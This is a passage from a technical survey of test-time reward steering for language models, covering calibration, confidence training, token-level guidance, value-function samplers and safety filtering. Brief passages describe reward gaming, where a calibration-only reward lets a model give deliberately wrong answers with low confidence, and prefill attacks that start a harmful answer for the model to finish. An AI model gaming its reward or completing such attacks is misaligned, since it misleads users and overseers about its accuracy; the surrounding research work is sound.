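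They ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematical and two factual sets, with up to 10,000 from each. Models that had only been through pretraining were well calibrated in nearly all cases when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy.

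Their explanation involves the same exponential tilt as steering. Take all the questions on which the model has confidence $c$ in its most common answer, and let $a$ be the fraction it gets right. Multiply the probability of every text that gives the most common answer by $e^{\tau}$ and renormalise. The average loss on the correct answers, which is the quantity that pretraining minimises, changes by

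$$-a\tau + \log\!\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right)$$

The slope of this expression at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. A small negative $\tau$ therefore lowers the loss if the model is overconfident, and a small positive $\tau$ lowers it if the model is underconfident. Since the expression is convex, no tilt of this kind helps when $c = a$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is calibrated exactly when no tilt that depends only on its own confidence can lower its loss. They then argue, with partial proofs, that pretraining finds such improvements whenever they are easy to learn.

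The improvement is easy only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small adapters on five Qwen2.5 models to predict that distribution directly from the question. Across the five models and three response styles, the adapter succeeded in the same cases where the model was well calibrated.

Further training to follow instructions often disturbed this calibration, typically by making models overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the pretrained model and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which was significantly miscalibrated. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and is another way of approaching a reward-tilted distribution.

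The other practice is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps before answering. It made pretrained models underconfident on mathematics problems. The most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy. This is consistent with the theory, because a model that has to work out an answer cannot predict it in advance.

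### When a tilted distribution stays calibrated

Steering changes how often each answer is sampled, so it also changes any confidence a user infers from those frequencies. In the four-answer example, the base model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Suppose that exactly one answer is right and that, over many such questions, each is right as often as its probability indicates. This assumption is stronger than semantic calibration, which concerns only the most common answer.

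A scorer now rates all four answers. Let $f_1(s)$ be the probability that it gives the score $s$ to a right answer, and $f_0(s)$ the probability that it gives that score to a wrong one. Suppose that, once we know which answer is right, the scores are independent of one another and of the base model's probabilities. If $y$ is the right answer, the probability of seeing all the scores is

$$f_1(s_y)\prod_{z \ne y} f_0(s_z) = \frac{f_1(s_y)}{f_0(s_y)}\prod_{z} f_0(s_z)$$

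The last product is the same whichever answer is right, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \text{ is right} \mid \text{scores}) \propto p(y)\,\frac{f_1(s_y)}{f_0(s_y)}$$

The tilted distribution is proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. It gives answers the correct probabilities for their scores exactly when $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is proportional to the likelihood ratio $f_1/f_0$, which measures how much more often right answers get a given score than wrong ones do. Any other tilt gets at least some of these probabilities wrong, although the errors may partly cancel in an average such as ECE.

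Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ is the correct strength for this scorer. D is then right 11% of the time and B 56%, as in the earlier table for the tilted distribution. A developer who wants more reward might lower $\beta$ to 0.02. The steered model would answer D 96% of the time, but D would still be right on only 11% of such questions. Setting $\beta$ lower than the evidence justifies always overstates the probability of the highest-scoring answer.

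A process reward model that returns a calibrated probability $s$ comes close to providing the ratio. If a fraction $\pi$ of the rollouts it was calibrated on were right, then

$$\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The second factor is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The appropriate reward is therefore $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, with $\beta = 1$. No single $\beta$ gives the same result with $s$ as the reward. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 should multiply an answer's weight by 6, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 should multiply it by 11. With $s$ as the reward and $\beta = 0.1$, the factors are about 20 and 2.5.

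The reward $\log s$, which conditions on the answer being right by multiplying its weight by $s$, can also produce overconfidence. If the scorer adds no new evidence and returns the base model's own calibrated probability for each answer, multiplying by $s$ squares the probabilities. After renormalization, A rises from 50% to 68%, even though it is still right only half the time. This happens because rollouts that give A are both more common and more often right, so A is overrepresented among the correct rollouts.

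The independence assumption can fail because scorers and language models learn from similar text and may favour the same familiar-looking mistakes. When they do, a high score for an answer the model already prefers is weaker evidence than the formula assumes, and the tilted distribution is again overconfident.

These calculations suggest that steering will usually damage calibration, but they don't establish how CarBoN affects it. Tang and colleagues' main results are accuracies, with no measure of confidence. Their models had already been trained to follow instructions and wrote out their reasoning, so they were probably not well calibrated before steering. If such a model is underconfident on some set of problems, concentrating its answers could even reduce its calibration error. One could check this with the rollouts that CarBoN already produces. At N = 256, there are 128 from before the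 fit and 128 from after it. For each group, one would compare the share of the most common answer with how often that answer is right.

### Choosing between questions and choosing between answers

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a program choose among its answers to a question. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model makes two guesses at one question, one of them right, and gives each a confidence of 1/2. It makes three guesses at another question, again with one right, and gives each a confidence of 1/3. These confidences show that the first question is easier, but a program that picks the answer with the highest confidence can't distinguish the right guess from the wrong ones on either question.

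AUROC can conceal the problem, because it is usually computed on answers pooled across questions. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two questions. It gets nine right on the easy question and gives all ten a confidence of 0.9, then gets one right on the hard question and gives all ten 0.1. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, although the confidence is useless for choosing among the attempts at either question.

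A scorer can also be perfect for best-of-N but terrible as an estimate of probability, as it would be if it always gave the right answer 0.02 and every wrong answer 0.01. The calibrated reward in *InfAlign* has a similar limitation. Its average is the same on every question, so it cannot show which questions are hard.

CarBoN and best-of-N rely on comparisons between answers to the same question, whereas a user deciding whether to check an answer, or a program deciding whether to give one, needs comparisons between questions. One signal can serve both purposes to some extent. Wu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to state its confidence and found that selecting answers by that confidence worked better than majority voting on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. On the same problems, the model's confidence separated correct from incorrect answers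 with an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, although the Qwen model's accuracy was only 39.5%, against 68.0% for GPT-5.

### Keeping a usable confidence

The approach that takes the least compute is to steer the answers but estimate confidence from unsteered samples. CarBoN's first batch comes from the unmodified model, so the share of that batch that agrees with the final answer can serve as the confidence without extra sampling. With 32 rollouts, this share has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. It also does not reflect what the scorer has contributed.

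There is evidence that agreement among ordinary samples works reasonably well as a measure of confidence, even for models trained to follow instructions. *Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared it with asking the model how confident it is. For Qwen2.5VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads text and images, the average ECE on three sets of text questions was 0.146 with ten samples per question and 0.337 when the model stated its confidence. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the models in the CarBoN experiments, the figures were 0.200 and 0.276. An ECE of 0.2 is still large, since it means confidence and accuracy typically differ by 20 percentage points.

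A developer with some labelled questions could also use them to correct the confidence after steering, while keeping the steering itself label-free. Temperature scaling would work here in its original sense. The developer would measure how often the steered model's answers are right at each level of agreement and adjust the reported confidence to match.

#### Training a model to state its confidence

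Training can make calibration part of the objective. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward simplifies to

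$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The first term grows with the true probability that the answer is right, and the second is zero only when the stated confidence equals that probability. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get the highest reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Yang and colleagues saw something like this when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with SaySelf, a method that rewards only calibration. The model's ECE on questions like those in training fell from 0.134 to 0.060, but its accuracy also fell, from 37.2% to 13.1%.

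The choice of penalty also matters, because with the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, the model could do better by being wrong on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn $0.5 - \log 2$, or about −0.19, on average, while a wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so low confidence was often justified. They trained it separately on mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness.

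| Training | Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, ordinary | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

On the kind of question used in training, calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects, where the model's confidences in conflicting answers to the same question sometimes added up to more than 1. The stated confidence also helped to choose an answer from several samples. Weighting each sample's vote by its confidence gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote, averaged over seven datasets.

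RLCR changes the weights and uses correct answers, and test-time steering is attractive because it does neither. A model trained with RLCR could still be the base model for steering, but CarBoN adds the same shift to the logits at every position, including where the model writes its confidence. If high-scoring rollouts tend to state high confidence, the fitted shift will make high confidence more common whether or not it is justified. A program could avoid this by switching off the shift before the model states its confidence.

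#### Training the spread of the answers

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, argue that stated confidence is unstable because a model can give the same answer in several responses but state quite different confidences. They train the distribution of answers instead. The model samples eight responses to a question, and each earns the usual reward for being right. A right response earns more if it agrees with the others, and a wrong one earns more if it disagrees with them. This should make right answers cluster and wrong ones scatter, so that agreement becomes a sign of correctness.

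For a Llama model, this training reduced the average ECE over four question sets from 0.173 to 0.108 and raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83. Accuracy on HotpotQA, the training task, rose from 18.8% to 27.0%, less than the 30.8% that ordinary training reached.

Steering especially affects the confidence of models trained this way, because that confidence depends entirely on how the samples spread. Yu and colleagues compute it as $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution over different answers, so it is 1 when all the samples agree. In the four-answer example, confidence is 0.32 for the base model and 0.53 after a tilt with $\beta = 0.1$. The increase reflects the strength of the tilt and would be the same if the scorer's ratings were unrelated to correctness.

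Calibrated confidence can also help decide where to use computation. Yang and colleagues train a model to state its confidence, then sample answers one at a time until the leading answer's total confidence is far enough above the runner-up's. The method was more accurate than majority voting and used as little as one twelfth of the samples. The same rule could reserve steering for questions on which the first few unsteered samples disagree, leaving confidence on the other questions unchanged.

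## How can reward change the choice of each token as the text is written?

Token-level guidance changes the model's probabilities as it writes, whereas CarBoN changes them only after a batch of answers is finished. For each candidate token, token-level guidance scores the text extended by that token and adds $w$ times the score to the token's log-probability.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to mix bleach with ammonia, and it has written "You should" so far. The numbers below are invented, and $w$ is 2.

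| Next token | Base probability | Log-probability | Score of extended text | Sum | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "try" | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.1 | −0.49 | 0.21 |
| "never" | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| "first" | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.5 | −0.61 | 0.18 |

Only the differences between the scores matter, so adding 10 to all three would change nothing. "Never" becomes the most likely token once $w$ exceeds 0.64. A program then draws a token and repeats the calculation at the next position.

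*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why it helps to apply reward while the text is being written. A model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a text is valid only if it contains no c. A 32-letter text is valid about once in 431,000 attempts, so best-of-N would almost always fail. A program that can check whether an unfinished text could still become valid rules out c at every step. In ordinary language, however, it is hard to get a reliable score for an unfinished text.

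### Where the score for an unfinished text comes from

The simplest approach is to apply a reward model trained on finished texts to unfinished ones. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) did this in *ARGS* for the ten most likely tokens at each position. They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people marked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. With a reward weight of $w = 1.5$, the average reward was 19.56% higher than when the model always took its most likely token.

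That percentage is hard to interpret. The reward model learns only from differences between two responses, so adding a constant to all its rewards would change the percentage but nothing else. The same reward model also both steered the text and graded it. GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated the guided response at least as good as the ordinary one in 64.33% of comparisons. As $w$ increased, the average reward rose and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a large $w$ favours short-term reward, which would mean that the scores of fragments poorly predicted the score of the finished text.

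In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain why this can happen. They prove that a reward model can fit preferences between finished texts perfectly and still give fragments arbitrary scores, because the training loss is computed only on finished texts. For example, it could score every finished text correctly and every fragment zero, in which case guidance would leave all the probabilities unchanged until the last token. The theorem describes only what training permits, and a real network's scores for fragments probably have some relation to quality. But a fragment that breaks off in mid-sentence also resembles a bad answer, so a token may score well merely because it completes the sentence.

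Rashid and colleagues address this by also training the reward model on fragments. They cut both responses in each pair to the same length and label the opening of the preferred response as the better one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between the scores of two openings gives the log-odds that people prefer the full response with the first opening to the one with the second. These odds depend on how the responses in the dataset continue, whereas the exact next-token rule depends on how the base model would continue. They also prove that the scores for each length correspond to a separate tilted distribution, so the guided model does not sample from any single one of them.

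#### Value functions

A value function gives the expected reward of a partly written text over its possible continuations. As with process reward models, developers train a network to predict the final score from a fragment, using many fragments that the base model has finished. Minimising the squared error moves the network's prediction towards the average score, which is the expected reward. FUDGE (2021) uses a classifier that predicts whether the finished text will have a desired property. Controlled Decoding (2023) and Value Augmented Sampling (2024) predict the expected reward $V$ and multiply each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $\lambda$ has the same role as $w$.

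For a yes-or-no reward, conditioning on success requires multiplying by $V$ itself. If one token raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%, this exact rule doubles its odds, while the exponential rule with $\lambda = 2$ raises them by only 2%. If another token raises the chance from 50% to 100%, the exact rule again doubles its odds, while the exponential rule multiplies them by 2.7. Exponential guidance therefore has almost no effect on hard questions, where success is unlikely whichever token comes next.

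For a general reward, the exact rule requires the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which is much harder to estimate than the average of $r$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and one continuation in 1,000 earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The true average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is about 23, but 90% of the time a sample of 100 continuations includes none that earn the reward, and the estimate is 1. A network can combine evidence from similar fragments, but it still has to learn from rare, very large values.

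GenARM's reward model scores text token by token. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from learning a value for each prefix. The reward model is itself a language model, and a text's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives to each token. The model is trained on preferences between finished texts, but every token receives its own part of the total reward. A single run of the model then scores every possible next token.

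ARGS needs 1,280 scores to generate a 128-token response with ten candidates per position, while best-of-64 needs 64. Storing earlier computations reduces the computation needed for each score, but the scoring work still grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Khanov and colleagues found little difference between 10 and 40 candidates, so a small number may be enough.

It is unclear which kind of score works best. Rashid and colleagues reported that their reward model for fragments did better than ARGS and Controlled Decoding. But on Llama-3.2-3B, Chittepu and colleagues found that a version of Controlled Decoding did better than the other two. They argue that a value function is sounder because the opening of a preferred response need not be better than the opening of a rejected one. They had to write their own version of Controlled Decoding because its code was not public, so implementation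 differences could explain some of the disagreement.

### How small errors multiply

Even a value estimate that is always within 10% of the truth can lead a guided model far from its target. In the three-letter example, the target gives equal probability to every text made of *a*'s and *b*'s. Suppose the estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*, and exact otherwise. The guided model then writes *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. The last column below gives the total variation distance between the guided model's distribution and the target.

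| Length of text | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, guided | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

All of these texts are still valid, so the error reduces variety but not reward. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the error also lowers the reward. The model writes zeros and ones, and the reward is the fraction of ones. In the target distribution, each token is a one 73% of the time. The value estimate lags by one token. It is correct for the text so far but ignores the candidate token, so it is the same for a zero and a one and gives no guidance. The model still writes ones only half the time, even though the estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of two.

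The probability of a complete guided text shows why the errors don't cancel. With $\hat V$ for the estimated average of the exponentiated reward,

$$\hat q(y) = \prod_t \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\,\hat V(y_{1:t})}{\sum_a p(a \mid y_{<t})\,\hat V(y_{<t}, a)}$$

For the true value function, each denominator equals the value of the text before the new token, so it cancels the numerator from the previous position. Only the final reward and a constant remain in the product. A network trained by regression doesn't satisfy this equality exactly, so a mismatch remains at every position, and small errors can compound.

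Some estimates avoid the problem by construction. Suppose $\hat V$ is the probability that a second language model gives to the text so far, divided by the base model's probability for it. Then the cancellation is exact, and the guided model reproduces the second model. The second model may still be poor, but its errors don't grow in this way. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this explains why value functions defined implicitly by a language model seem to guide better than explicitly trained ones.

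### Deleting tokens as well as adding them

To handle ordinary value estimates, the sampler VGB can delete tokens as well as add them. It starts from an empty text and takes a random walk. At each step it does nothing with probability one half, which ensures that the walk converges to a stable distribution. Otherwise it deletes the last token, with weight $\hat V(y_{1:t})$, or adds a token $a$, with weight $p(a \mid y_{1:t})\,\hat V(y_{1:t}, a)$.

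Suppose the current text has an estimated value of 0.4. The model can continue with one token of probability 0.7, leading to a value of 0.1, or another of probability 0.3, leading to a value of 0.2. Multiplying probability by value gives these continuations weights of 0.07 and 0.06, while deleting the last token has a weight of 0.4, the current text's value. So when VGB moves, it deletes the last token about 75% of the time. This lets VGB undo a token when the resulting text has a high estimated value but its continuations have low ones.

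The sampler can reach the right distribution even when the estimates for unfinished texts are wrong. If a text $v$ extends a text $u$ by one token, the walk moves from $u$ to $v$ with weight $p(v \mid u)\,\hat V(v)$ and back with weight $\hat V(v)$. Multiplying these weights by $p(u)$ and $p(v)$ respectively gives the same number, $p(v)\,\hat V(v)$. In the long run, the time the walk spends at each text is proportional to the sum of these numbers over its connections. A complete text has only one connection, to the text without its last token, so its share is proportional to $p(v)\,\hat V(v)$. If the program uses the actual exponentiated reward for complete texts, their shares match the tilted distribution exactly, and errors at unfinished texts affect only how long the walk takes.

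The main theorem assumes that the final reward is exact and that every other estimate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value. Let $H$ be the number of tokens, or the number of blocks if the program writes several tokens at a time. After roughly $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, the walk is at a complete text with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$. If the walk ends at a complete text, the distribution of that text can be made as close to the target as desired. Repeating the walk until this happens takes about $H^3$ steps in total, which a modified version can reduce to about $H^2$.

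If the estimates are exact, the weights for adding a token sum to the weight for deleting one, so the walk is equally likely to move forwards or backwards. This is why the number of steps grows with the square of the text's length, $H$. For 1,000 tokens, $H^2$ is a million steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary writing. Using blocks of 50 tokens reduces this to 400 steps, but the program must then find good blocks by sampling because it can't list them all.

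A learned value function is unlikely to be accurate for every possible fragment. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which needs accuracy only on average over texts from the target and doesn't need an exact final reward. It limits how much the sampler can underweight most of the target's texts, but the limit is very loose. With 20 blocks and estimates typically within a factor of two, texts that make up 90% of the target's probability could still be up to 38,400 times less likely under the sampler than under the target.

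The experiments support the theory on small problems. One used a small network trained from scratch to write balanced brackets. VGB reached a combination of accuracy and variety that neither of two block-by-block sampling methods beat on both measures when they used a comparable number of queries to the network. In another, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. The error in the distribution of the test cases' lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 with ordinary guidance, and their variety was almost identical. VGB usually needed more computation, and these experiments don't show whether it helps a large model to reason. The implementations of VGB also stopped at the first complete text, which could bias the results and isn't covered by the theorem.

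### Resampling partial texts

Particle filtering also uses scores for unfinished texts but does not change the logits. The base model writes several texts in parallel and pauses at intervals, such as after each reasoning step. The program weights each text by its new score divided by its previous score. It then draws the same number of texts from this set with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight, and the model continues from those.

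If four partial solutions have weights of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the next round contains on average 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4 copies of them. Copies can then diverge, because the model samples each continuation separately. A partial solution with a low score has some chance of surviving, which helps if the score was wrong, whereas beam search always keeps the highest-scoring ones.

When the successive ratios are multiplied, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score divided by the initial one. With enough texts, the method approaches the tilted distribution even if the intermediate scores are inaccurate, as long as the last weight uses the actual final reward. Zhao and colleagues use learned estimates of $\psi$ for the weights to make sampling more efficient. With only a few texts, however, all the remaining ones may soon share the same opening, and an early scoring error can permanently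 remove the only sound approach.

Particle filtering scores every text at every pause, so 64 solutions with ten pauses each need 640 scores, ten times as many as best-of-64. Because it needs no logits, it can work with a commercial model that returns only text, provided the model can continue a partial answer. But it can only choose among continuations that the base model writes.

### Intervening only at selected tokens

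Guiding every token also changes answers that needed no correction. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the probabilities alone unless a token looks dangerous. A small network reads the base model's hidden state and estimates $V$, the chance that the finished response will be safe. The program draws a token as usual and accepts it if $V$ is at least some threshold $c$. Otherwise it draws again, and if every candidate in a batch fails, it takes the one with the highest $V$.

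With the true $V$, the threshold limits how often the filter interferes with responses that would have been safe anyway. If the base model responds safely with probability $p$, then

$$\Pr(V \text{ falls below } c \text{ at some point} \mid \text{safe response}) \le \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

This is because, among responses that end safely, the odds of an unsafe ending, $(1-V)/V$, have the same average at every position. Since odds can't be negative, they rarely rise far above their starting value of $(1-p)/p$. For a model that is safe 84% of the time, the filter interferes with at most 5% of safe responses at $c = 0.2$ and 19% at $c = 0.5$. A learned estimate of $V$ can break this guarantee, so Einbinder and colleagues adjust the threshold on a separate set of safe responses.

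The table shows how often responses were harmless on three sets of prompts, with and without random noise added to the value estimates. The noise had twice the standard deviation of the estimates.

| Prompts | Base model | Filtered | Controlled Decoding | Filtered, noisy | Controlled Decoding, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 79.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
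| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 89.5% | 87.0% |

Einbinder and colleagues present this as evidence that filtering is more robust to errors. Filtering did still perform better with the noise, but its score on PKU-SafeRLHF fell by six points, while Controlled Decoding's did not fall. Controlled Decoding was also run with $\lambda$ set to 0.2, so even a change in $V$ from 0 to 1 multiplies a token's odds by only 1.22. When guidance is this weak, the accuracy of the value estimates has little effect. The same Llama model supplied the safety labels for training the value network and judged the final responses, which may favour all the methods that use that network.

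Limiting how often a method intervenes can reduce performance. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) studied a related approach in which a second language model, instead of a reward, suggests a token whenever the base model's prediction is uncertain. Pairs of models in which the second one supplied more than 20% of the tokens tended to do worse, but the frequent intervention was mainly a sign of poor guidance. Capping the suggestions at 15% reduced performance further on difficult pairs because it removed good suggestions along with bad ones.

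### Following the gradient of the reward

The methods so far use the reward model only to score texts that already exist. But a reward model is a neural network, so a program can also compute its gradient, which shows which changes to a text would raise its score. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this gradient to revise the logits. The base model first writes a complete draft. The program then adjusts the logits at every position of the draft, in several steps, to raise a weighted sum of the reward and the draft's log-probability. It draws the first token again from its revised logits. If the token has changed, the model writes a new draft from it, and the program keeps the change only if the new draft has a higher reward. The program then moves to the next token.

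The program saves computation by skipping tokens the model is already confident about and reusing earlier drafts. In the main tests, it wrote at most eight drafts per question. With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, it rejected 28.9% of the changes proposed using the gradient, compared with 66.5% of those proposed by ordinary sampling. The gradient therefore finds better tokens, at least according to the reward model's scores.

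The gains in accuracy were smaller. The same model solved 80.4% of MATH-500, against 77.8% with best-of-8 and 80.2% with RAP, a tree-search method. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025 it reached 20.0%, below the 22.5% from a majority vote among eight answers. The paper also reports up to 40.2% fewer model calls than its baselines, but it counts processing an entire draft at once as a single call, the same as generating one token, so this figure is a poor measure of the time saved. The language model and the reward model must also share a vocabulary, which limits the choice of reward model.

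GGRO (Lin and Zhang, 2026, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*) uses the gradient to choose a token and inserts it directly into the text. It does this only where the next-token distribution has high entropy, meaning that the model is unsure how to continue. The model then writes until the next uncertain position. GGRO tries several inserted tokens this way and keeps the segment with the highest reward.

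Lin and Zhang tested GGRO against attacks in which someone writes the beginning of a harmful answer and leaves the model to finish it. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without guidance, 43.1% with ARGS, 34.3% with best-of-64 and 26.2% with GGRO. At the entropy threshold that worked best in a smaller test, inserted tokens made up 9.7% of the text. The model refused 3.6% of harmless requests with GGRO, 0.4% with best-of-64 and 6.0% without guidance.

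The gradient mattered less for reasoning. GGRO raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 44.1% to 54.0%. Sampling the segments normally and only selecting among them still gave 52.9%, so most of the gain came from selection. GGRO was slower than best-of-64 and ARGS on short chatbot responses but much faster on these long answers, taking 367 minutes for 100 questions, compared with 1,293 for best-of-64 and 1,455 for ARGS.

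### Setting the weight with a cost constraint

Developers often want helpful responses that are also safe, and have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Chittepu and colleagues derive this weight from a limit on harm. Their method, LARA, uses a reward $r$ for helpfulness and a cost $c$ for harmfulness, and replaces the reward with

$$r_\lambda(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, c(x, y)$$

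Here $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. The overall strength of the steering, $w$ or $1/\beta$, is a separate choice. Raising $\lambda$ can only lower the average cost under the tilted distribution, so a program can find the right value by binary search. The search uses sampled responses to a small set of prompts and needs no human labels beyond those that trained the two scorers.

In the earlier four-answer example with $\beta = 0.5$, suppose that answer B has a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 0. The ordinary tilted distribution gives B a probability of 0.56, so the average cost is also 0.56. Lowering it to 0.25 requires $\lambda = 0.66$. The limit applies to the average over all prompts, so some prompts may still get responses whose harm is far above the limit.

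The calculation is exact for samples from the tilted distribution over whole answers. Chittepu and colleagues extend it to best-of-N, which only approximates that distribution. For token-level guidance, they call $\lambda$ a heuristic because the guided model samples from a different distribution.

In tests of LARA on 1,024 prompts with Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-N with the calculated weight gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model frozen. Separate reward and cost models rated all the token-level methods as less helpful than the model without guidance, but also less harmful. GPT-4o-mini gave a broadly similar ranking, but its ratings of best-of-N hardly changed with $\lambda$. It tended to rate helpful responses as harmless, so it may have been a poor judge of the trade-off.

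## Where does the signal come from when there are no labels?

CarBoN never uses the correct answer to the question it is working on, but the developers of its scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, needed a great many correct answers to train it. Some methods use no trained scorer and instead steer by how much a model's samples agree or how certain its predictions are.

### How the scorer got its labels

To build the scorer, the Qwen team began with about 500,000 mathematics questions with known answers (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*).

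1. Qwen mathematics models with 7 and 72 billion parameters wrote six to eight solutions to each question.
2. A program split every solution into steps, and a model finished the solution eight times from each step.
3. A step counted as correct if at least one of the eight continuations reached the known answer. If none did, it counted as wrong, and the program discarded all later steps.
4. A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checked the reasoning step by step. The team kept a solution only if this judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was. In a trial with 860,000 solutions, about 40% survived.
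5. The team replaced the output layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a small network that returns one number, and trained the result to predict the label at the end of each step.

The labels from step 3 are noisy. Suppose a step is sound but the problem is so hard that each continuation has only a 10% chance of success. All eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the step counts as wrong. If a step is wrong but each continuation still has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the step counts as correct 57% of the time. Requiring more than one success would let fewer wrong steps count as correct but make more sound steps count as wrong, and Zhang and colleagues found that it made the scorer worse.

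They measured the effect of this noise using ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which the first error, if any, is marked. The F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. A scorer trained only on continuations had an F1 of 40.1, one trained on human judgments had 56.5 with less than a third as much data, and the finished Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had 73.5.

The work of Zhang and colleagues weakens the case for CarBoN's use of the last step's score. They found that the last score worked best for scorers trained only on continuations, where each score is a forecast of the final answer. For scorers trained on human or model judgments of each step, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on both kinds of data, and they multiplied its scores in their main tests.

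### Where labels enter

The table compares CarBoN with a chatbot steered by a reward model trained on preferences.

| Stage | CarBoN | Chatbot with a preference-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Training the scorer | Known answers to about 500,000 questions | Choices between pairs of responses, by people or another model |
| Choosing settings | Answers to MATH training questions, to compare 16 temperatures | Depends on the method; the reward model's own scores may be enough |
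| Steering and selecting | None | None |
| Evaluation | Exact match with the known answers | New judgments, or the scores of a reward model |

"Without labels" describes only the third row. Tang and colleagues could apply CarBoN to a new mathematics question that nobody has solved, but in a field without a scorer, they would first have to build one.

A preference-trained reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of someone preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ is

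$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

A reward gap of 1 between two responses corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the one with the higher reward, and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Each label records which response someone preferred, not whether either was good. If both responses contain the same false claim, the choice between them provides no evidence against it. In mathematics, by contrast, a program can use one known answer to label every step of many solutions.

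### Agreement among samples

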